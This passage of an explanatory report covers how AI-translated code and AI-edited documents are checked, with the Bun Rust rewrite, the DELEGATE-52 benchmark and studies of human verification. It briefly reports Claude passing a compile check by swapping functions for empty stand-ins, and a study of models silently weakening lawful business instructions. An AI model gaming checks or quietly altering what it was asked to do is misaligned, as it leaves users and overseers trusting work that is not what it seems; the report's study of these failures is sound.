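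AdaTrans repairs its translations until they produce the expected answers recorded for each programming problem. For seven of the 100 problems in the re-test, the original C program doesn't produce those answers, so a translation can't both pass the tests and preserve the C program's behavior.

About half of the defects in ACTOR's translations involve reading numbers. C's standard functions for this skip a space before a number, and given 3.14 where a whole number should be, they read the 3 and stop. Rust's standard function rejects both inputs. Some programmers would prefer the stricter behaviour, but it would break a program that has to read old files with numbers aligned in columns by spaces.

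### The rewrite of Bun

The systems in the re-test mostly translated small programs. Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, is far larger, and people download its command-line program more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so the developer was reporting on their own project and their employer's model.

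Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, such as one that would have freed the same memory twice.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs along with JavaScript, so the model did not have to translate them. On one version of Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were running, which would have exposed the problem with VERT's model checker.

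Weaker checks had been easy to satisfy. At one stage Claude was told to get each part of the program to compile, and it did so by replacing some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds.

The Rust version could also fail a test because it improved on the original. One test gives Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passes only if Bun reports an error, because the Zig version ran out of memory on such files. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

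By 8 July 2026, about eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 *regressions*, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. They had fixed all of them. Sumner gives four examples:

| Zig version | Rust version | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Updated a list of files as part of an assertion | Skipped the update in the version for users, which sometimes broke live reloading of web pages | Rust removes this kind of assertion, and any work inside it, from release builds |
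| Ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text | Crashed | The Rust function accepts only an even number of bytes |
| Had room for 8.4 million long file names | Had room for 270,272, which some real projects exceeded | Claude left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048 |
| Printed the package name "oxfmt" | Printed "oxfmtr" | The Rust code processed colour markers after inserting the name, not before |

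Most of the 19 errors came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Someone comparing the two texts line by line, as the Oxford paper recommends for prose, could easily approve such code. The placeholder is an exception, because a comment beside it marked the value as temporary and a search for such comments would have found it.

Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is about one per 28,000 lines, which is a good result for any rewrite of this size. But it counts only the faults noticed by early July. Some people were already using the Rust version by then, including users of Claude Code from 17 June, but the first stable release came on 20 August, according to the announcement *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks after that, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced fixes for 202 issues. The update also added features and repaired unrelated faults, so that total is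 not a count of translation errors.

Since the merge, the team has run a fuzzer continuously on the parts of Bun that read code and settings files. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner does not describe running the Zig and Rust versions side by side on new inputs, as Hassnain did with C and Rust. That comparison would be harder to interpret for Bun because the team deliberately changed some behaviour. The new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, and each would show up as a difference.

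### Stronger checks and what they assume

The simplest improvement is to compare the programs on inputs that were not available to the model while it revised its translation, so that a translation can't pass merely because it fits the tests. The comparison can still miss errors if whoever generates the inputs overlooks a relevant kind. A million new inputs for Zopfli would not have included the empty file if they had all followed the same minimum length.

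Planting bugs tests that assumption, because a check that misses many of them is probably missing real errors too. The share of planted bugs that a check catches is useful only if they resemble the mistakes models make, and changing one symbol is not much like storing an option in the wrong variable. Some planted changes also have no effect on what a program does, so even a perfect check might not catch all of them. But the method doesn't require knowing the real errors, and it would have shown immediately that VERT's model checker passed everything.

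*Symbolic testing* runs a function on symbols instead of particular values. If the input is x and the function adds 40, the result is the expression x + 40. When the program reaches a choice, such as "if x is less than 100", the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. It then compares the expressions from the original program and its translation, so one comparison can cover billions of inputs.

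Bai and Palit (2025), in *RustAssure*, applied this to 176 C functions that several models had translated. GPT-4o's translations compiled for 89.8% of the functions, and 72% of those gave matching expressions, or about 65% of the total. One error they found was in a function that decodes characters. If the second byte of a character is invalid, both versions report the same error, but the C returns the first byte and the Rust returns a half-decoded value. The library's tests check only the error report, so they miss the difference.

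RustAssure examines each function separately, replacing the result of any function it calls with an unknown value. This keeps the problem small and lets the tool test one function even when others don't compile. The method assumes that the replaced functions behave the same way in both languages. The tool checks whether expressions have the same form, not whether they are mathematically equal, so it can treat two correct ways of writing the same calculation as different. Bai and Palit report that 86% to 88% of its warnings on two libraries were correct.

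Hassnain later found an error that RustAssure's method cannot detect. A library for reading tables can distinguish an empty field from one that contains an empty pair of quotation marks, but GPT-4o's translation treats them as the same. The library passes each field to a function that the user supplies. RustAssure replaces calls to such functions with stand-ins, so it can't observe the fields that the library passes.

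A formal proof can cover every input at once. Suppose that somebody corrected the hexagonal program so that its series added 4i − 3 at each step i. Both programs then give 0 for n = 0. When n increases by one step, from n − 1 to n, the C program's formula grows by

> n(2n − 1) − (n − 1)(2n − 3) = 4n − 3

which is exactly what the Rust program adds. The two therefore agree for every n, with no need to try any of them. But the proof treats n as an ordinary whole number. On a real machine it holds only up to n = 32,768, after which the result no longer fits and the C has no defined answer. Even a correct proof can only establish the statement that somebody wrote down, and it relies on the compilers to translate both programs properly.

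Proofs also become much harder as programs grow. Dehghan and colleagues relied on tests because they found that formal methods can handle parts of a program but struggle with a whole collection of source files. Heimdall is the only system in Hassnain's survey whose check was tested on translations known to be wrong. That check is symbolic, and the system works on small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. A team translating a program the size of Bun might prove that a few critical functions are equivalent to the originals, but it would still have to rely on tests for the rest.

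## Working documents edited many times

Translating a program leaves the original intact, so a tester can run both versions and compare them. But people repeatedly edit and save documents such as budgets and subtitles. If a language model makes the edits, each one uses the previous edit's output as its source. An error in the third version then becomes part of the source for the fourth, so a fourth version that preserves the error is still faithful to its source.

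In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make 20 edits in a row to real documents from 52 professional fields. By the end, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average.

### Using the original as the answer key

Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version of the edited document, and experts would need a long time to write thousands of these. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, one instruction is to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category, and the next is to merge the files back into one in date order. If both edits are correct, the result matches the original ledger, so the original serves as the answer key. The model receives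 each instruction in a new session, so it has only the current files to work from.

The method is a *round trip*, like the Harvard author's translation into Spanish and back, and it catches some errors and hides others. These are invented mistakes in splitting the ledger, each followed by a perfect merge:

| Mistake in the split | Merged ledger |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a train ticket | The entry is missing |
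| Copies $18.40 as $184.00 | The amount is wrong |
| Puts the train ticket in the food file, with its wording unchanged | Identical to the original |

The misfiled ticket returns to its place by date, which removes the evidence that it was misfiled. Laban and colleagues accept this limit and describe their score as a measure of how well content survives editing, not of the quality of any single edit.

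In research on translation between human languages, round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences, according to the review in *INVAR-Agri* (2026). This suggests that round trips are better for comparing models than for deciding whether to trust a particular document.

A model could also get a perfect score by returning the file untouched. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of the steps, but only part of it in 17%. A partial edit is easier to undo than a complete one, so the scores are probably a little too high.

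### The test and its results

The collection, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 *work environments*. Each has a document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits don't require. The fields include accounting, crystallography, music notation and weaving. A run is ten round trips, or 20 edits.

For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, while changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The table shows the average scores of six models. The last column, calculated from the first, is the score each would have reached if every round trip had done the same proportional damage:

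| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, with constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 0% |

Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready for Python programming, the only field for which most were ready. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for only 11 of the 52 fields.

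A lower score can mean that text is wrong rather than missing. Deletions explained 70% to 73% of the damage in the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. A user may notice that a file has shrunk by half, but a file of the right length with altered figures looks normal.

GPT-5.2 did better on repetitive, heavily structured files than on ordinary prose. It also did better on local changes to the text than on edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying.

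### How the damage accumulates

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% in its first round trip. If each of the ten round trips had kept the same share of what remained, the final score would have been

> 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or about 72%. The measured score was 80.9%, so the damage slowed down. It did so late. After six round trips, Gemini's score was 83.9%, close to the 82.3% that constant loss predicts. The last four round trips then cost only three points, where constant loss would have cost ten.

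The slowdown is probably due in part to the design of the test. An environment has about seven pairs of edits on average, so a run of ten round trips usually starts to repeat them towards the end. Repeated edits do much less harm than varied ones. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 ended at 87.1% when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times and at 66.9% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that ten different pairs would have done more damage than they measured in their main test, so the damage may not slow down for a user whose requests keep changing.

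But GPT-5.4's losses shrank from the start, before any edit was repeated, so something else must contribute. Some documents may be much more fragile than others. Suppose that 74 of every 100 documents never lose anything, and the other 26 lose 12.3% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average would then be 96.8% after one round trip and 81.0% after ten, almost exactly Gemini's figures. After ten round trips, most documents would be intact and the rest would have kept about 27% of their content, so none would be near the 81% average.

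In individual runs, the losses came in jumps. Laban and colleagues counted every round trip that lowered the score by at least ten points. Only 38% of Gemini's runs contained such a drop, but these drops made up 86% of its total loss and averaged about 50 points per affected run. For every model, drops of this size accounted for at least 80% of the loss. A document is therefore more likely to survive several edits nearly intact and then lose a large part of its content in one than to degrade slightly with each edit, like a photocopy of a photocopy.

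A short trial is a poor guide to how well a model handles many edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. In runs of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score kept falling, reaching 58.7%, although it fell more slowly in the second half.

*MT-Web2Code* (2026) tested whether later edits fail because the document is already damaged, which round trips can't show. Its 13 coding agents built and modified web pages over several turns. Quality fell substantially when each turn started from the agent's own previous output, but the agents did about equally well on early and late turns when each turn started from a correct page. The later tasks were therefore no harder, so the inherited errors must explain the decline.

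### Tools, longer documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for a few models. These are GPT-5.4's scores:

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| With tools for reading files, writing files and running code | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Without the irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Five documents cut to 1,000 tokens each | 97.3% | 91.4% |
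| The same five at 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

In the main test, the model received every file in its prompt and wrote out the edited files in full. All four models that were also given tools did worse with them, by six points on average. A program can change one line without touching the others, but the models mostly used the tools to write whole files again. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for only 10%.

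Removing the irrelevant files raised the final scores of all four models in that experiment, by three to eight points. Adding a few related documents in case they are useful therefore makes the Oxford method work less well, and the difference would barely show in a test of one or two edits.

Laban and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 0.7 points lower for each extra 1,000 tokens of document length after two edits, and 3.6 points lower after 20. The effect of length therefore grew fivefold while the number of edits grew tenfold. This seems milder than their conclusion that document length and the number of edits "compound multiplicatively". The result also comes from one model and five documents.

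### Why each field needed its own comparison

Writing 52 comparison programs was laborious. Early versions rejected correct documents over trivial formatting differences, and the researchers had to repair the programs repeatedly. They therefore tested whether a general method would have worked as well. They scored 9,851 reconstructed documents against their originals, first with standard measures of text similarity and then by asking GPT-5.4 to rate how equivalent each pair was from 0 to 100.

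None of these methods tracked the purpose-built scores closely. GPT-5.4 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.474 on the harder half of the sample, which contains only documents within 20% of the original's length. Squaring a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in one score the other captures, here about 22%. The paper's statement that general methods captured at most 25% of the variance is based on this calculation. On the whole sample, which includes files that had obviously shrunk or grown, GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.634, which corresponds to about 40% of the variance.

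Of the two kinds of general method, measures that compare words or characters penalised harmless changes, such as a reordered list. The model judges were too generous, because a document with a few serious errors still looks much like its original. An accountant would reject a ledger with one wrong amount in 200 entries, even though it is nearly identical to the correct one by any general standard.

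A language model could still be useful for checking edits, despite the test's results. Laban and colleagues asked for a single rating of the whole document, and a judge told to list every changed amount might find more errors. Their own scores also depend on choices, such as giving a recipe's ingredients twice the weight of its tips, and a judge could reasonably weight them differently without having missed an error.

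### Objections and newer models

Software developers responded quickly to the results. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a commenter called simonw wrote that experienced users already know not to pass long content through a model. The commenter argued that the tools in the experiment didn't avoid this, because reading a file and writing it out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Coding products usually also offer a command that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

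The objection is a good one, though the models could have made such replacements by running code. Microsoft's researchers agreed in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that their tools did not represent commercial systems, and they called DELEGATE-52 a stress test. They added that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, but gave no measurements of one that does.

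*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested edits to the settings files that control computer systems. When the model rewrote the whole file, the result depended heavily on which model was used. Sonnet made the right change and nothing else in 405 of 415 runs, while a weaker model, Flash, succeeded in 2.4% of runs and usually reformatted the whole file. When the model only named the setting and its new value, and an ordinary program made the change, all 415 runs were correct. Asking the model to list the lines to remove and add was the worst method, because the lists almost never matched the file exactly. A more tolerant program could have applied some of them.

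Letting a program make the change protects the rest of the file, but the program will insert a wrong value as reliably as a right one. This method also suits only changes that somebody can specify narrowly. It doesn't suit splitting a ledger by category, for example, because that requires a decision about every entry.

DELEGATE-52 also covers only edits that can be undone, which excludes shortening a report or improving its style. Laban and colleagues made more edits reversible by having models keep records, such as a file listing the sections' original order. A round trip can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused an error. If both did equal damage, each would account for about 1.6 points of Gemini's first loss of 3.2%, but the merge might have caused nearly all of it. The researchers didn't give the same tasks to people, so the scores don't show whether a person would do better.

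The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. Laban and colleagues point out that scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so a current model would probably score higher than any in the table.

Later studies of other tasks suggest that models still make unrequested changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that leading models asked to fix a bug often changed much more code than the repair needed, even when the result worked. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 altered or weakened the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against an average of 5.8% for the other 13. AlShikh tested single drafts, so the results don't show how errors build up over repeated edits,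 but if a model softens a clause in one draft, the next edit will start from the softened clause.

### Comparing versions line by line

Edits are easier to check than summaries because most of an edited document should be identical to its source. A program can compare the two versions line by line and show only the differences, in what programmers call a *diff*. The time needed to check an edit therefore depends on the size of the change, not the length of the document. If a user asks for one date in the ledger to be corrected and the diff shows a second change, from $18.40 to $184.00, the user can spot the error in seconds without reading the other entries.

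That advantage disappears when a change touches every line. In another comment on the paper, twobitshifter described a case where somebody asked a model to update the comment at the top of each file in a program. The model wrote a script that also changed the invisible characters that end each line. A plain diff then marks every line as different, which makes any real error hard to find. Most comparison programs can ignore changes to line endings, but they can't ignore a rewording of every sentence.

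A legitimate restructuring has the same effect. Splitting the ledger moves each entry to another file, so a diff shows the whole ledger deleted and every entry newly written. The user needs to compare something that the edit should have left unchanged:

| Edit | What a program can compare | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the entries by payee | Both versions, after sorting them the same way | Entries in the wrong order |
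| Split the ledger by category | The original entries and the pooled entries from all the files | An entry in the wrong file |
| Convert the amounts to euros | Each new amount and the old one times the exchange rate | A wrong exchange rate, if both use it |
| Rewrite the notes for the public | Names, dates and figures | A changed meaning |

Comparing totals is quicker but catches fewer errors, since swapping the amounts of two entries leaves the total unchanged. A user could also check the split ledger by merging the files with an ordinary program and comparing the result with the original. This is Laban and colleagues' round trip, except that the merge is reliable, so any difference must come from the split. Somebody still has to compare the meaning of each passage in the rewritten notes with the original, as with a summary.

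Automatic tests of the file itself can miss errors. Danjou, in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, argues that programmers already have the remedy in tests and in *linters*, programs that scan code for likely mistakes, but concedes that a linter will pass a dose changed from 5 mg to 50 mg, because both are valid. Comparing the visible text may miss errors too. *WordEval* (2026), a test of edits to Word files, reports failures that neither the text nor a screenshot reveals. For example, a heading that the model has typed in large bold letters may look right but be missing from the automatic table of contents.

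When a document is edited many times, the user has to choose which version to compare it with. A diff against the previous version is short, but it won't show an error missed five edits ago. A diff against the original will show that error along with every change the user wanted since. Checking each edit before requesting the next avoids the problem, and keeping all the versions lets the user trace an error to the edit that introduced it. Because most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came in large drops, even a crude check after each edit, such as counting the ledger's entries, would catch some of the worst losses. It would miss altered amounts, which better models produce more often than missing entries.

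Finally, a diff can't show text that should have changed and didn't. Suppose a researcher corrects a success rate in a results table from 91% to 84%, but the abstract still says "more than nine in ten". The diff shows only the correct edit. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether models carry such corrections through a scientific manuscript. When the dependent statements were implicit or freely worded, the best system missed about 30% of the necessary changes. To find missed changes, a reviewer has to search the unchanged text for everything that relied on the old figure.

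## People checking outputs against the source

A reviewer with the source and unlimited time could find most of the errors described so far, but the Oxford proposal depends on ordinary readers finding them in the time they are willing to spend. Experiments with planted errors give some idea of how well people find them when they check the source, and records of clicks and mouse movements suggest how often people check.

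### Three ways of checking an extracted answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested what kind of help people need to check a model's answers. They took three news articles about threatened animals and had a language model extract five pieces of information from each, such as the location of the study and its main finding. The model made no mistakes in these 15 answers, so the researchers had it write a plausible but wrong alternative to each. They then asked members of the public to accept or reject each answer in a mix where about 30% were wrong.

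The 162 participants worked in three groups of 54. One group could open the full article. The second saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
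| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages above them. For example, people with the explanation accepted 86.5 of every 100 answers and judged 80.8 correctly, so they must have accepted about 69 of the 70 right answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

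The explanation group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because most answers were right and anyone who accepted nearly everything would score well. Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups, although the explanation group missed more than half of the errors and another group missed a fifth.

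The passages saved time and don't seem to have made people miss more errors, but people who used them rejected about one right answer in six. These mistaken rejections matter more when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At the same rates, a reader would catch eight of them and reject about 157 right answers. In practice, readers who kept finding their suspicions unfounded would probably become less suspicious and then miss more errors.

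The wrong answers were also conspicuous. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland, the wrong answer gave the study's location as Alberta, Canada. Another named drones with thermal cameras, where the article described motion-triggered cameras on the ground. People who had the whole article still missed about a quarter of such errors. They would presumably miss more of the subtler errors that models often make, such as a conclusion that is slightly too broad.

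The rates also cover only people who opened the supporting material, because Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's answers about an article if the participant had not opened it, and replaced anyone who repeatedly failed to open it. But the participants were not experts and had no use for the data, so someone who knew the subject and needed an accurate dataset might do better.

### Why an explanation can make checking worse

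Irons and colleagues relate their result to older research on automation. Machines that gather information usually help people, but when a machine also recommends a decision, people stop engaging with the details and so are less likely to notice when it is wrong. With the passages, participants had to make the comparison themselves, whereas the explanation had already made it for them.

The explanation raised participants' trust in the system that had produced the answers, which averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 with the full article and 4.3 with the passages. Participants did not trust the explanation itself any more than other groups trusted the article or the passages. People who trusted the system more also accepted more of its answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that this could become a cycle, in which people who accept many answers come to see the system as accurate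 and so scrutinize the next ones less.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, participants were mostly reading arguments for the answers while believing they were reading assessments. A model told to assess each answer neutrally would mislead people less often, though it still would whenever its assessment was wrong.

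Other experiments have had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, describes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. In that study, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. The reviewers attribute the difference to sources making answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

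Irons and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three kinds of help when the answer was a short fact, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, though that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, and readers who couldn't confirm an answer tended to reject it.

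### Annotators who approve mostly correct summaries

People who label summaries for research have the source in front of them and are told to compare the summary with it. Researchers use their verdicts to decide which automatic checkers to trust. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked in *Averaging Bias* whether these annotators apply the all-or-nothing rule.

Most collections record only one human verdict per summary, so nobody can see directly how the annotators treated each sentence. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge the sentences separately, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, and then combined the judgements in two ways. Take a summary of three sentences, one of them unsupported:

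> minimum of (1, 1, 0) = 0
>
> average of (1, 1, 0) ≈ 0.67

If annotators follow the all-or-nothing rule, their verdicts should correlate more closely with the minimum than with the average, because the average can still be high when an output is only mostly right.

In two of the four collections, the verdicts correlated more closely with the average whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, this was so for three of the five models. Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had approved but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. An annotator compared a sample of the rejected sentences with the source:

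| Collection | Judges for which the average fitted better | Approved summaries that all five judges faulted | Sampled sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

This suggests that roughly three in ten approved summaries in AggreFact-Other contain a real error, compared with less than 4% in AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The samples are small, and the method misses any error that even one of the five models failed to detect. HaluEval is weaker evidence about annotators because its faithful summaries come from the highlights published with news articles, and some of the confirmed faults there are scraps of website text.

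The correlations must also be interpreted carefully, because the judge models' mistakes distort the minimum more than the average. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of fully supported eight-sentence summaries will pass under the minimum, while the average falls slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how accurate a judge must be for the comparison to be valid. They tested the five judges against human labels for 492 sentences, and all were accurate enough.

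They call the tendency *averaging bias* and suggest that annotators form an overall impression of a summary instead of verifying each part. But annotators who applied the rule but overlooked some errors would produce much the same pattern of correlations. If an annotator notices each bad sentence half of the time, a summary with one bad sentence passes 50% of the time and a summary with three passes 12.5% of the time. Either way, the recipient gets an approved summary that contains errors, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions would help annotators who judge by overall impression, while careless or overloaded annotators need a smaller task.

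Either way, the labels distort the tests built on them. Suppose people approved 100 summaries, 30 of which contain one unsupported sentence. A perfect checker would reject those 30 and be marked wrong on each, while a lenient checker that passes any mostly correct summary would be marked right on all 100. Developers who choose checkers by their agreement with these labels will tend to choose lenient ones, and a model trained on the labels may learn to accept a single unsupported sentence. The two AggreFact collections belong to a larger set that developers use to test verifiers such as MiniCheck, so the distortion affects some of the reliability figures for automatic detectors.

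One remedy is to have annotators mark the exact words that lack support. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection annotated this way, paid graduates $25 an hour and had two of them work independently on each response. The two agreed 91.8% of the time about whole responses but only 78.8% of the time about the particular words. Marking the words at least shows other people what each annotator objected to, so they can settle disagreements by checking the source.

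### How often people open the sources

Annotators and participants in experiments check outputs because someone pays them to, but ordinary users have to decide to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they verify chatbots' answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always do, and 39 said they never do.

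Recorded behaviour is less impressive. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Depending on the participant, answers came with no citations, one or five. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%.

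The two results are compatible. Of the participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least one during the session, so many could truthfully say they sometimes check, even though most answers went unchecked. The measure also overstates checking, because a web address can show that a source is irrelevant but not whether it supports the claim.

In a study of nine commercial systems, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded the mouse movements and clicks of 12 students. They asked the students to judge the accuracy of the answers, which should have encouraged checking. The students hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, and they paid less attention to the other systems' references. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems,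 and some may have already known the answers, since one question was why leaves change colour in autumn.

Citations affect trust even when nobody reads them. Ding and colleagues replaced some participants' citations with ones taken at random from answers to other people's questions. On their ten-point scale, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones lowered that gain by 0.27:

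> 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

Trust was therefore only about an eighth of a point higher with random citations than with no citations. Ding and colleagues say that citations raised trust even when they were random, but both figures are uncertain enough that a difference this small could be chance. Participants evidently noticed something wrong with many of the random citations.

People who checked a citation also gave the answer a lower rating. Their doubt may have led them to check, so the result doesn't prove that checking reduces trust. Ding and colleagues predicted it on the grounds that people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. They also found that people who had checked a random citation did not trust the following answers any less. If bad citations don't make users more careful, a system can keep providing them without losing much credibility.

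Many users look for errors by reading the answer without comparing it with anything else. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), more than half of the users who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. This will not work for a fluent summary that says the opposite of its source. One participant described a safer habit of having the model shorten or rearrange only texts the participant had written. People know their own writing well enough to notice many changes without rereading it, but they lose this advantage when the source is somebody else's report.

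### The missing comparison

The Oxford argument implies that people will catch more errors when a model transforms supplied material than when it answers freely. No experiment that tests this directly has turned up. To run one, researchers could give two groups of readers the same text with the same errors, provide the source to one group and leave the other to search the web, and compare how many errors each group found and how long it took.

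Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, one comes close. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 77 people do both kinds of task with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. In one task, people summarized a 700-word scientific article, which was on the screen beside the chatbot. The chatbot's version had 11 errors, one of which changed what sneezing flushes out from particulates to cells. In another task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with a search engine available, and the chatbot's advice had 20 errors, such as wrong ticket prices.

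For each task, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. They report the distribution of scores but do not statistically compare the two tasks. A simple comparison would mean little because the errors differ in difficulty, and a participant who leaves a museum out of the itinerary removes its wrong ticket price without noticing the error.

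The records of mouse and keyboard activity are more informative about how people check. In the article task, some people began by scrolling through the article without touching the chatbot, and none of them kept many of the errors. People who kept many errors skimmed and then pasted in long blocks of text near the end. Careful readers may be more likely both to scroll through the article first and to catch errors, so making everyone scroll first would not necessarily help.

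### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping the check is often described as laziness, but sometimes it is a reasonable decision. Checking takes time, and the time is worth spending only if the check is likely enough to prevent a sufficiently costly error:

> checking pays if: cost of checking < chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided

If a summary has 40 sentences and 1% of such sentences are unsupported, it will contain 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 errors on average. A reader who catches 70% of errors would reduce that average to 0.12. About one summary in three would contain at least one error before the check, and about one in nine afterwards.

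Now suppose that each sentence takes 33 seconds to check, the average with retrieved passages in the CSIRO experiment, and that the reader's time is worth $60 an hour. Checking the summary takes 22 minutes and costs $22. Since it removes 0.28 errors on average, it pays only if an error would cost more than $22 ÷ 0.28, or about $79. The same calculation for better models gives:

| Unsupported sentences | Expected errors in 40 sentences | Left after a check that catches 70% | Loss per error at which checking pays |
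|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.12 | $79 |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.06 | $157 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.012 | $786 |

When errors become ten times rarer, a check catches a tenth as many, but it takes the same effort because the reader still has to go through all 40 sentences. Readers therefore have less reason to check a better model's output, and if they stop, more errors can get through. If the error rate halves from 1% to 0.5% and the reader stops checking, the expected number of errors that get through rises from 0.12 to 0.2. The error rate would have to fall below 0.3% before unchecked summaries contained fewer errors than checked summaries did at 1%.

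Readers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Participants in the CSIRO experiment saw a wrong answer about a third of the time, which rewarded them for paying attention. Someone who has checked 200 sentences without finding an error has little reason to expect one in the next sentence, and may approve it after a glance. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification for this reason, and note that most experiments record only whether people followed the model's advice.

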